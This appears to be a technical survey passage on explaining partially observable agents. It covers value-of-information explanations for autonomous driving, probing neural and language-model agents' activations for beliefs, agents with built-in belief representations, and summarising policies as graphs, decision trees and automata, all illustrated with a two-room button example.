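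A second counterfactual can separate these cases, by letting the agent take the action but preventing it from learning from the result. In the random-start version, an agent that learns nothing from its first failed b still holds a belief of 0.5, so it presses b again, fails again and only then learns that it is in room 1. It reaches the goal on the fourth step, for 0.729. The first b is then worth

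0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.865

instead of 0.905. The lesson from a failed first press is worth about 0.04, and most of the value of b comes from the chance that it works at once.

For comparison, suppose each failed b carries a penalty of 0.3 and the agent has the extra action that only reveals its room. Pressing b first is now worth 0.755 and looking first 0.855, so the agent looks. If looking revealed nothing, it would waste a step and be worth about 0.770.

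| Action | Influence of information (ε = 0.1) | Value lost if the agent learns nothing from the action |
|---|---|---|
| First b in the random-start version | 3.2 bits after a failure, 0 after a success | 0.04 |
| Looking, when a failed b costs 0.3 | 4.2 bits in either room | 0.09 |
| Guessing "up" at the junction | 3.2 bits if the guess is wrong, 0 if it is right | 0 |

The last column distinguishes the failed b from the wrong guess, which the influence of information cannot do. Calculating that column requires a model of the environment, as does Sequential Information Probing. Without one, an explainer can still check whether an agent acts differently after different results of an action. If the agent never does, the action was not a useful test for that agent, even if the designer intended it as one.

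### Driving models and a real vehicle

Mahmud and colleagues evaluated their method on four small POMDPs of driving situations: an unprotected left turn (12 states), a crossing of two roads (12), an intersection with a traffic light (24) and an encounter with a pedestrian (36). In each, they ranked the features by value of information at the start of a run and by the absolute size of their influence over the whole run. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, depending on the model and the variant. It was highest for the left turn and lowest for the crossing.

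The value of information thus helps predict which features will affect the vehicle's behaviour. But the comparison used the absolute size of the influence, so it does not test whether the sign of the influence separates information-seeking from goal-seeking behaviour. The models are also tiny, and each has only a few features to rank.

The choice of variant can change the explanation. The value rankings from the fixed-length and myopic variants had a correlation of 0.82 for the left turn but 0.19 for the pedestrian. An explainer who reports that one feature mattered most should therefore state how long the imagined information lasted and whether the agent could plan for it.

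Much of the computation happens before the vehicle drives. The procedure must be solved for every set of features, so the number of cases doubles with each added feature, and the fixed-length variant slows disproportionately as K grows. For continuous states, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the counterfactual values, and the resulting explanations varied more between training runs. They suggest averaging over several networks.

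They also added explanations based on the value of information to a real autonomous vehicle, whose decision module combines many small POMDPs. The developers' screen shows a question mark over each modelled feature, and the mark becomes more opaque as the value of knowing the feature rises. During a test drive, the vehicle waited at a red light with no visible mark on the light. When the light turned green, the vehicle stayed still for a moment and a bright question mark appeared on the light, because the system was still unsure that it had changed. Fainter marks appeared on an oncoming car, which would matter once the vehicle had crossed. The system generated explanations for about 20 POMDPs, each 10 times a second.

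The display gives developers a plausible reason for the pause, and they can look for a fault when a feature that should matter has no mark. Mahmud and colleagues did no user study and leave this to future work, so it is unknown whether people read a question mark on the light as "the vehicle is unsure", which is close to correct, or as "the vehicle cannot see the light". Some may also take a missing mark to mean that the vehicle is certain, which does not follow because uncertainty and value are different.

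### Whether explanations help people rely on a robot

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill generate explanations from a robot's POMDP and measure their effect on trust and team performance. They note that people trust an autonomous system more accurately when they understand its decisions more accurately. Earlier studies found that explanations written by hand could keep a team effective even when the system made mistakes. Wang, Pynadath and Hill argue that existing algorithms for generating explanations did not make a robot's quantitative reasoning, including its uncertainty, clear enough to its human teammates.

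*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper, compares automatically generated explanations with one another. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) warn that teammates often cannot understand even optimal behaviour, and may then use the system when they should not or stop using it when they should continue.

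Calibration is a stricter standard for an explanation than whether people like it or trust the robot more after hearing it. In the random-start version, a well-calibrated teammate would expect the first press of b to fail half the time but still expect the agent to reach the goal by the third step. Someone who heard only "it pressed b to reach the goal" might mistake a failed press for a malfunction and intervene just as the agent had learned where it was.

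## Reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activations

The autonomous vehicle could display what it was unsure of because its software computes a belief. An agent built on a neural network usually has only a memory state whose meaning its designers did not specify. If that memory state contains a belief in some form, reading the belief would show whether the agent pressed b because it was unsure which room it was in or because it was sure but mistaken. Researchers look for such beliefs with probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations.

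### How a probe works

Suppose an explainer wants to know whether an agent's memory state contains its room in the two-room example.

1. The explainer runs the agent many times and records the memory state m at every step.
2. A simulator supplies a label for each step, such as the room the agent was in.
3. The explainer fits a small model that predicts the label from m. The simplest is a linear probe, Wm + c, where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants. Fitting changes W and c but leaves the agent as it was.
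4. The explainer tests the probe on new runs.
5. The explainer repeats the procedure on something that should contain less, such as the current observation alone or an untrained copy of the network, and compares the scores.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can find more, but it may also compute something itself that the explainer then attributes to the agent. Suppose the agent's memory only lists every press of a. In the fixed-start version, the agent is in room 2 whenever the number of presses is odd. A small neural network can learn to compute this from the list, so it would identify the room even if the agent never had. No weighted sum of the list can distinguish odd from even, so a linear probe would succeed only if the memory already held the result in a simpler form.

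### Probing for the state or for the belief

The choice of label matters most when the agent cannot know its state. The best agent in the random-start version presses b first. If that fails, it presses a and then b again.

| Step | What has happened so far | Correct belief that the agent is in room 2 | Best possible accuracy in naming the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | b failed | 0 | 100% |
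| 3 | b failed, then the agent pressed a | 1 | 100% |

At the first step, no probe can name the room more than half of the time, however large the probe is and however well the agent keeps track of things. Half of the runs end after one press and the other half last three steps, so first steps make up half of all "room" moments. Over whole runs, the best possible accuracy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

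An explainer who expected a score near 100% might conclude from 75% that the agent models its situation poorly, even though 75% is the highest possible score.

A belief probe avoids this problem because its labels are probabilities. At step 1 the label is 0.5 for each room, and a probe can match it exactly. Researchers often score belief probes by R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average label. A belief probe could reach an R² of 1 for the agent in the table.

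The explainer can also recover the belief by training a probe on state labels to output a probability for each room. The probe's best output is how often each room occurs with that memory state. This frequency is the belief if the memory state keeps everything relevant from the history. But an output of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a memory with no information about the room would also produce it. To tell the two cases apart, the explainer has to check steps where the history determines the room, such as steps 2 and 3.

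Even a perfect score can mislead, because the step number alone determines the belief in the table. A memory that contained only a clock would therefore pass both kinds of probe. The explainer can rule this out by forcing the agent to take unusual actions. If the agent presses b twice and fails twice, it is in room 1 at step 3, but a probe of a clock-only memory would still predict room 2.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) probes the activations of a language-model agent on a grid with 39 squares, a key and a door. Before the agent wrote out its reasoning, the probe identified its exact square 34.8% of the time, against 2.56% for guessing. The probe's most probable square was at most one step from the true one in 95.5% of cases. After the reasoning, exact accuracy fell to 13.1% and accuracy within one step fell to 60.8%, so the results also depend on when the activations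 are read. It is unclear whether the 34.8% accuracy reveals a weakness in the agent without knowing how precisely its history allowed it to locate itself.

### Why Othello avoids the problem

The best-known probing results come from Othello, a game in which the history of moves determines the state of the board. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on game records to predict the next move. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), it reliably outputs legal moves even though it was never given the board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed its activations for the contents of the board. Non-linear probes recovered the board with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

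The moves played so far determine every disc on the board, so the correct belief about the board is always a certainty. A state probe and a belief probe have the same labels here, and the ceiling is 100%. The fixed-start version of the two-room example is the same kind of case. (The moves do not determine how skilled the players are. A belief about everything that affects the next move would have to cover that too.)

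Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe works if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. Both labels describe the same board, but converting one into the other requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the turn with the disc's ownership. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because of their labels. An explainer whose probe finds nothing should try other ways of describing the same state before concluding that the agent does not represent it.

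*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the work to seven language models and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. These results concern representations of the state, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "world model" for something that also predicts the effects of actions.

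Poker is closer to the random-start version, because the moves do not reveal the opponents' cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-style model on records of poker hands and probed it for each hand's rank and equity. Rank follows from the cards in view, while equity, roughly the chance of winning, depends on unseen cards. The team decoded both, mostly with non-linear probes, and the results correlated with the theoretical beliefs. For equity, the explainer has to calculate the label from the rules of the game, since no single hidden card gives the right answer.

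### Memory in agents that learn from reward

An ordinary training objective has no term for beliefs, so it isn't obvious that agents should develop them. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, trained five kinds of recurrent network with Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-learning. They knew the rules of each environment, so they could compute the correct belief after any history, exactly when there were few states and approximately otherwise.

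Instead of a probe's accuracy, they estimated the mutual information between the memory state and the belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Like accuracy, this measure depends on whether the memory is compared with the belief or with the state of the environment. For the agent in the table above, the belief takes three values, with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, so a perfect memory would have 1.5 bits of mutual information with the belief but only 0.5 bits with the room itself.

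One of the environments was a T-maze with a corridor of length 50 and a treasure in one arm. The reward and the mutual information rose together during training, with a linear correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits of mutual information, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

The correlation was weaker in the other three environments. It was 0.55 in a T-maze where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one with probability 0.3, so that the agent could lose track of its position. It was 0.59 in Mountain Hike, where the agent walks over hilly ground and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude, and 0.60 in a version where the agent also had to work out which way it was facing.

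Reward and mutual information both grow with training, so part of each correlation may only reflect how long a network had trained. Mutual information also reveals little about the form in which information is stored, so a high score does not show that the network computes a belief. A memory that stored the raw history would score the maximum, because the belief is a function of the history.

The 5-bit threshold is also far more than the agent needs to act well. In the ordinary T-maze, it only has to remember one bit, the location of the treasure, because it can see when it has reached the junction. But these networks learn to estimate values, and with discounting the value depends on how far away the treasure is, which probably explains why they also kept track of their position.

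Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables irrelevant to the task, each drifting at random and observed through a noisy sensor. During training, the mutual information between the agent's memory and the belief about these variables fell, while that for the relevant variables rose. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, however, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. Ranking what an agent "knows" by the number of bits would therefore put the irrelevant variables first.

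#### Beliefs that help to predict reward

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto et al., 2023) used linear probes on networks that only predicted reward. In its two tasks, taken from experiments with mice, an odour is followed by a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in the harder task 10% of trials bring no reward. The belief that a reward is coming therefore starts at 0.9 after the odour in the harder task and drops as time passes without one. If no reward has come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, the belief is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

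They divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds, which gave 25 states, and trained 12 networks of 50 units for each task with TD learning. A linear probe for the 25 probabilities reached an average R² of 0.61 in the easier task and 0.67 in the harder one, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the same networks before training. Training made the networks more belief-like, but the untrained networks already reached about three fifths of the trained score.

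They also fitted probes to the true state and scored them by log-likelihood, which rewards a probe for giving the true state a high probability. They used the correct belief's score as the ceiling, since on average nothing based on the same observations can score higher. The trained networks came close to this ceiling. An explainer needs this comparison whenever a state probe's score looks low.

Further experiments limit what one can infer from such scores. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward as accurately as a model that used the correct belief, but their activations revealed much less of that belief. A network can predict reward, which is a single number, without separating all 25 states, so an agent can behave as if it had the full belief without having it.

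Conversely, the researchers could decode both beliefs and states from networks with suitable random weights, in which training changed only the final readout of value. The activations of a large random network depend on its recent inputs in many different ways, and a fitted probe can combine them into almost any signal that depends on those inputs. The probe's success then shows only that the information reached the network.

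Changes in activity over time distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. In the harder task, the effect of an odour on correct beliefs disappears after about 15 steps, and the effect of a reward disappears sooner. In both tasks, odours also affected the activity of every trained network for longer than rewards did. The best random networks took about 200 steps to settle after either one. Hennig and colleagues consider this difference a more robust sign of a task-specific representation than the probe scores. However, the agent's actions change nothing in their tasks, and they point out that an agent that explores only part of an environment may not acquire beliefs about the rest.

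### Belief geometry in transformers

Training a model to predict observations favors keeping the whole belief more strongly than training an agent only on reward does. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests prediction-trained models on sequences of symbols from a process that moves between hidden states and outputs a symbol at each move. The observer takes no actions, so the correct belief follows the POMDP update with the action left out.

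One example is a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who has seen nothing gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third, and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. After seeing "10", the observer thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. After "01", for example, the digit after next must be 0. A model that merged the three beliefs would predict that digit less accurately.

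The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear probe from its activations to the beliefs. The probe's outputs formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

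A second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between these beliefs in the transformer's activations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer therefore distinguished between beliefs even when they gave the same prediction. No single layer, including the last, contained all these distinctions, and the full pattern appeared only when the activations of every layer were joined.

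These systems had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues note that a hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without a linear representation of the belief, so the task does not require one, though training tends to produce it.

#### Larger models and several unknowns at once

A joint belief about 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million entries, more than a network has room for, but if the facts are independent, the network can store just 20 probabilities instead. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies this kind of compression, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies it to two agents that influence each other. The second paper proves that if the two agents' hidden states start out independent, the joint belief remains a product of one belief about each, so a network can store the two beliefs separately without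 losing information. Transformers that learned to predict such interactions developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs.

Ordinary environments often lack this structure. In the buildings where the two buttons may have swapped functions, the agent knows neither its room nor the wiring. If its first press of b fails, three of the four combinations of room and wiring remain, each with probability 1/3. The agent is then in room 1 with probability 2/3, and the wiring is normal with probability 1/3. Multiplying these gives 2/9 for "room 1 with normal wiring", but the correct probability is 1/3. Separate probes for room and wiring could therefore each be exactly right and still fail to capture that the two are now correlated.

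Language models trained on large amounts of text can also form such beliefs about a new process while reading a sequence from it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fitted belief probes to several processes. The probes fit less well over the first 250 symbols, where the models' own predictions were still poor, with an R² of 0.94 for some processes but below 0.6 for others. At that stage the model is still learning the rules as well as tracking the state, so the correct belief of an observer who already knows the rules is too demanding a standard.

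*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data. A large teacher model writes text while steered by one of eight features arranged in a ring, and the active feature occasionally shifts to a neighbour. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learns from this text. One control model learns from unsteered text, and another from text in which the active feature jumps at random among the eight. The second control sees the same features, and its training rewards tracking them equally, but its data contains no ring structure. Comparing the main model with this control can separate what a network learns about how a hidden variable moves from what it learns just by seeing the variable's values.

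### What a probe cannot settle

In all these studies, the researchers knew the hidden states and could compute or approximate the correct belief, but someone explaining a deployed agent usually can't. The explainer must choose which states to probe for, and may leave out something the agent tracks. Shai and colleagues point out that computing the correct belief becomes infeasible as the process and sequences grow.

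The correct belief may also be the wrong standard for the agent. The agent that assumes the fixed start but acts in the random-start version behaves at step 1 as if it were certain to be in room 1. Its memory state is then the same in every run, and the correct belief is always 0.5, so a belief probe learns to map that memory state to 0.5. The probe's output suggests that the agent is rightly unsure, although it is confidently mistaken. The agent's first action shows this, because an unsure agent would start with b, and this one starts with a.

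A missing distinction need not be a defect either. An agent that always presses b in the blue room has no reason to remember which variant of the room it is in. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) found a case of this in agents that learned to reach a goal without vision. Their memories contained map-like information about their surroundings but kept little about excursions and detours that did not matter for the goal. To judge such a memory, the explainer should ask which distinctions affect the best action and probe for those. (Another approach, which the next section covers, merges memory states into a small automaton without naming hidden states in advance.)

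Theorems discussed later, in connection with recovering world models, show that competent agents must keep belief-like memory. These checks are still needed because the theorems do not show where in a network the memory is or how to read it.

### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the agent may not use it, as the random networks in Hennig and colleagues' study illustrate. To test whether the agent uses the information, the explainer changes the activations so that the decoded belief changes, then observes what the agent does.

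With a linear probe, the change is simple to compute. Let p = w·m + c be the probe's reading of the probability of room 2, where w lists the weights. To move the reading to a chosen value p*, the explainer replaces the memory state with

m′ = m + ((p* − p) / ‖w‖²) w.

This is the smallest change that does so. The explainer then lets the agent continue from m′ with its observation unchanged. The memory swaps described earlier replace everything the agent remembers, whereas this change alters one reading and leaves the rest as close as possible to what it was.

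In the two-room example, suppose an agent has trained with many different starting odds and is told the odds at the start of each run. We calculated that the best first action changes from a to b when the probability of room 2 rises above about 0.25. As the explainer moves the reading from 0.1 to 0.9, an agent that uses its belief well should switch near 0.25. An agent that switches near 0.5 is acting as if it were in whichever room is more likely, and one that never switches is not using this reading to choose its first action.

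A change in behaviour is not conclusive on its own, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. The explainer should also try pushes of the same size in random directions and, as with memory swaps, keep the altered state within the range that occurs in normal runs. If behaviour does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the belief that the probe did not find.

In a test of this kind, Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and in certain situations its moves changed accordingly. Nanda and colleagues also controlled the model's behaviour, using simple vector arithmetic along directions that their linear probes had found. There is less evidence of this kind for beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues measured activations without altering them, as did Hennig and colleagues, and Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly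 test whether the transformer uses its belief representation to update beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* includes causal effect in its hypothesis about what networks learn, which is the right standard.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a language model for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the shape that beliefs would produce. It finds the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The same shape can also arise without any belief, when features divide a range of contexts among themselves. If a group represents a real mixture of possibilities, the mixture should predict better than the best single feature. Only one group passed both this kind of predictive test and a causal intervention, and the paper presents even that result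 as preliminary.

### Agents with a belief built in

Designers can avoid some of this trouble by giving an agent an explicit belief. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of weighted guesses about the state, called particles. After every action, the filter moves the particles according to the environment's rules and reweights them by how well they fit the new observation. A second network, the encoder, turns the set into a fixed-length list of numbers for the policy.

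They name interpretability as one of two main advantages. After a failure, investigators could check whether the belief was inconsistent with the true state or the policy had made a poor decision. This would help with the agent that wrongly assumes the fixed start, because its particles would all be in room 1, immediately revealing the mistake that a probe concealed. But the experiments measure success rates on eight tasks and include no attempt to diagnose a failure from the particles.

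Explanations based on the particles could still mislead, because the policy acts on the encoder's output and does not receive the particles. In one task, a target hides in one of two arrangements of dens that have the same average position and the same spread. An investigator looking at the particles could tell the arrangements apart, but a policy that received only the average and the spread could not. An explanation based on the particles would then wrongly imply that the agent could distinguish them.

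Another task asks the agent to identify a hidden whole number between 1 and 50 from noisy hints that always have the same parity as the answer. The agent succeeded 22% of the time when its encoder, a Set Transformer, learned only from reward. Success rose to 62% when the encoder first learned to reconstruct the particles and then stayed fixed, and to 87% when it first learned to predict the probability of each number. On two rescue tasks that required comparing groups of particles, learning to reconstruct them helped little. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding from which one can rebuild the belief is not necessarily a good input for control. Probing faces the same problem, because decodable information is not necessarily useful.

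In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Xiao (2026) modifies RWKV, a type of recurrent network, so that the policy receives the agent's estimate, μ, and its uncertainty, Σ. Xiao calls this pair a belief state. In the pilot task, the agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the amount of noise is also hidden. The agent can wait, for a small penalty, or guess the label.

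The design's average return was 0.919, compared with 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary. With more noise than in training, the returns were 0.650 and 0.643, respectively. These gaps are smaller than the reported variation between training runs, so the design neither clearly helped nor hurt.

The design does not guarantee that Σ measures uncertainty, because the basic version learns from reward alone and may use the two quantities in other ways. In a variant, Xiao trained them towards the correct values from the simulator, which he describes as a practical path to more interpretable states. This variant earned less reward under the heavier noise, 0.634. Xiao also measured calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches how often it is right, but he took the confidence from the agent's scores for the two guesses, not from Σ. Whether a person could read the agent's uncertainty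 from Σ remains untested, so an explainer would still have to probe these numbers like any others.

Language-model agents offer a third option because they can write down their beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has agents write a line listing the answers they still consider possible, and compares that list with the answers the evidence allows. Because the correct set is known, the paper can attribute mistakes to either the belief or the decision, as Gupta and colleagues propose for particles.

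Both kinds of mistake occurred. In one group of tasks, most of the premature answers from an agent without the paper's training came with a written belief that still named several possibilities, so the agent answered against its own stated belief. In another group, 38 to 72% of premature answers came with an overconfident written belief. On turns where the written belief named a single answer although the evidence left several open, the agent answered 71.6 to 99.4% of the time. An explainer who read only the written beliefs would have understood the overconfident answers, but not the answers that contradicted the written belief.

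## Summarising a policy as a graph, a tree or an automaton

A probe reads one quantity from an agent's memory at one moment. People who approve or supervise an agent usually also want an overview of how it behaves across whole runs. The common way to provide one is to group situations, assign each group an action, and record how the agent moves between groups. Grouping situations by single observations can make an agent that follows a simple plan look random.

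### How the summaries are built

#### Abstract policy graphs

In an abstract policy graph, each node stands for a set of states that the agent treats alike, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one set to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds such graphs from a trained policy, its value function and a record of transitions, with each state described by yes-or-no features.

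1. Sort the transitions by the action the agent takes.
2. For each feature in each group, compute the importance (q₀ − q₁)√(p₀p₁). Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group in which the feature is absent and present, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states.
3. Find the largest importance, ignoring its sign, and split that group on that feature. Repeat until no importance exceeds a threshold.
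4. For each final group, count how often its transitions lead to each of the others.

Predicting several steps ahead also requires the Markov assumption that the next node depends only on the current one. Topin and Veloso tested this on an invented manufacturing task in which the state is the list of items the agent holds. The graph predicted the agent's later actions consistently well when the task was deterministic. But when making an item used up its ingredients only some of the time, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps, probably because each node averages over its states. The agent sees every item in this task, so the test doesn't show how well the graph predicts when part of the state is hidden.

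#### Policy graphs from recorded behaviour

*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent using only recordings of what it did. The explainer writes a list of predicates that turn each situation into a short description, such as "holds an onion, and the pot is empty", which becomes a node in the graph. Counting then gives the probability of each action at each node and of each node that follows. Multiplying these along a path gives the path's probability, again under the Markov assumption. The explainer can also propose a goal, such as delivering soup, and compute how likely the agent is to reach it from any node.

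*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the work, notes that some decisions require memory of earlier states. But the predicates in both papers describe only the current situation.

#### Distilled decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input to choose an action. To distil an agent into a tree, the explainer records pairs of the agent's inputs and actions and fits the tree to them. A small mistake by the tree can lead to situations the agent rarely visited, for which the tree has little training data. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, therefore lets the tree act, records what the original agent would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and refits the tree with these pairs added. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action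 has worse consequences.

### A fixed plan that looks random

In the fixed-start version of the two-room example, the agent with one bit of memory always presses a and then b. Every run adds the same two records. In the first, the agent presses a in "room" and stays in "room". In the second, it presses b in "room" and reaches the goal. A graph over observations therefore has a single "room" node, in which the agent takes each action half the time.

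This graph gives a probability of 1/2 to reaching the goal on the first press, 1/4 to the real run and 1/4 to all longer runs together, so three quarters of the probability falls on runs that never happen. This error is hard to see from the averages, because the graph predicts exactly the right number of steps per run, two, and an average reward of 0.909, close to the true 0.9.

The graph also misrepresents the buttons. The agent pressed b only in room 2, so b appears to work every time. The procedure of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues for finding out how the agent will get from "room" to the goal returns "press b", because "room" already counts as a place where b achieves the goal. An agent that started in room 1 and followed this advice would never get out.

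The method of Topin and Veloso fails differently. If the explainer groups the transitions by recorded action, "room" falls in both the a group and the b group. But the algorithm's lookup table stores only one group per state, so the group it handles last overwrites the other. If the b group is last, the graph happens to be correct, with a leading to b and b ending the run. If the a group is last, the graph shows an agent that presses a forever. The result depends on the order in which the designer numbered the actions.

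A distilled tree receives the input "room" every time, so it has nothing to split on and consists of a single leaf. Whichever button that leaf gives, the tree matches half of the agent's actions and earns 0. VIPER's extra rounds cannot help, because the agent presses different buttons for the same input.

Recording the true state instead of the observation solves the problem here, since the agent always presses a in room 1 and b in room 2. It does not solve the random-start version, because even a perfect record of the environment leaves out what the agent knew. In that version, half of the best agent's records for room 1 are b, from when it was unsure where it was, and half are a, from when it knew.

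### Recognising the failure in practice

An explainer who cannot see the hidden state has to rely on symptoms, each of which can have another cause.

| Symptom | In the two rooms | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions at one node, although the agent does not randomise | a and b at 50% each | The explainer's predicates merge situations that the agent can tell apart |
| Low fidelity (the share of the agent's actions that the summary reproduces) that more data does not raise | The tree stays at 50% | A limit on the size of the tree |
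| Predicted paths that never occur | b on the first press, with probability 1/2 | A node averages over states that lead to different places |

To separate these causes, the explainer can first describe the current situation in more detail and allow a larger tree. If the gap remains, the explainer can add earlier observations and actions. In the fixed-start version, adding the previous action allows a tree with two leaves to reproduce every ordinary run. The tree gives a if there was no previous action and b if the previous action was a. But if the explainer forces the agent to press a twice, the agent's bit stands for room 1 and the agent presses a again, while the tree gives b.

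Longer histories also split the data among more nodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that, for predicates in general, a more detailed description can express more, but each situation then occurs less often in the recordings, so its probabilities are less reliable. They add that the critical situations, which most need explaining, are often the rarest.

A probability near one half can come from mixing runs in which an agent's partner behaved differently, rather than from the agent's indecision. In the cooking game Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined a node in which an agent stands at a finished pot with a dish in its hand. The agent went on to deliver the soup with a probability of only 0.505. They traced this to its partner, which often picks up a dish too and can then no longer help with the cooking. In many of these cases, the first agent leaves the serving to its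 partner.

Running the summary as an agent is a stronger test than comparing averages. An agent that followed the one-node graph would behave like the coin-flipping agent and earn 0.647 instead of 0.9.

### Trees and rules over beliefs

If an agent's choices depend on what it knows, the summary can use the belief as its input. A belief over many states is a long list of probabilities, so *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) condenses it into "epistemic features". Each feature is the probability, under the current belief, that a simple statement about the state, such as "the goal is at (0, 0)", is true.

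Their running example has two hidden bits, x and y, and a reward at every step that ends with the bits equal. The agent can check whether they are equal, flip x, or do nothing. It should check first, flip x if they differ, and otherwise leave them alone. The probability that x is 1 is one half before the check and after either result, and the same is true of y, so features about single bits cannot distinguish the three beliefs. The probability that both bits are 1 can, because it is 1/4 before the check, 1/2 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. The resulting tree is:

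- if the probability that both bits are 1 is 0, flip x;
- if it is above 0 but at most 1/4, check;
- otherwise, do nothing.

The tree is correct, but a reader has to work out that "both bits are 1" is used in place of "the bits are equal". A feature can have a clear meaning and still express the reason for an action indirectly.

In the two-room example, the tree needs only one test, whether the probability of room 2 is above about 0.25, where the best first action changes. If it is, the agent presses b, and otherwise it presses a. The same tree covers the fixed start, the random start and other starting odds.

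#### Size compared with automata

Laforest and colleagues start from a near-optimal policy that a planning program computes from the POMDP, and collect the beliefs the policy can reach within 100 steps. If any two of these beliefs have the same features but no suitable action in common, the researchers allow statements that combine more facts. They then fit a tree of unlimited depth, which gives a suitable action at every collected belief. As an alternative, they look for a linear rule, which does not always exist. It gives each feature a weight for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

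Simple features usually sufficed on versions of Wumpus (finding treasure among hidden monsters), Rock-Sample, Mastermind and Minesweeper. Features using statements about single facts failed to separate the beliefs in 0.72% of the Mastermind problems, and 2.31% of the Wumpus problems had no linear rule. Allowing statements about two facts reduced these figures to 0% and 0.53%, respectively.

They compared the results with finite-state controllers, which are automata with actions on their nodes and observations on their edges. Every kind of summary grew roughly in proportion to the number of beliefs, which was at most a few hundred. The controllers seemed the most compact overall, but trees over statements of up to three facts were about as small, and smaller on Minesweeper. Computing times were of the same order of magnitude. The experiments measured size and time and included no human readers,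 so the claim that belief features are easier to understand is supported only by argument.

The approach needs the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities to build the tree and to follow it, since each step requires updating the features of the belief. Following an edge in a controller takes much less computation than this update.

#### When the agent's belief is not the correct one

Laforest and colleagues summarise policies that take the correct belief as input, but a trained network may act on something else. For the agent that wrongly assumes the fixed start, the correct belief is 0.5 both when it presses a and when it then presses b, so a tree over the correct belief again has two actions for one input. If such a tree has low fidelity despite good features and a sound model, that is evidence that the agent is not tracking the correct belief.

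### Automata extracted from recurrent agents

An automaton needs no belief. Its nodes stand for whatever the agent remembers. The agent with one bit of memory in the fixed-start version becomes:

| Node | Action | Next node after "room" | After "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | a | 2 | does not occur |
| 2 | b | does not occur in ordinary runs | the run is over |

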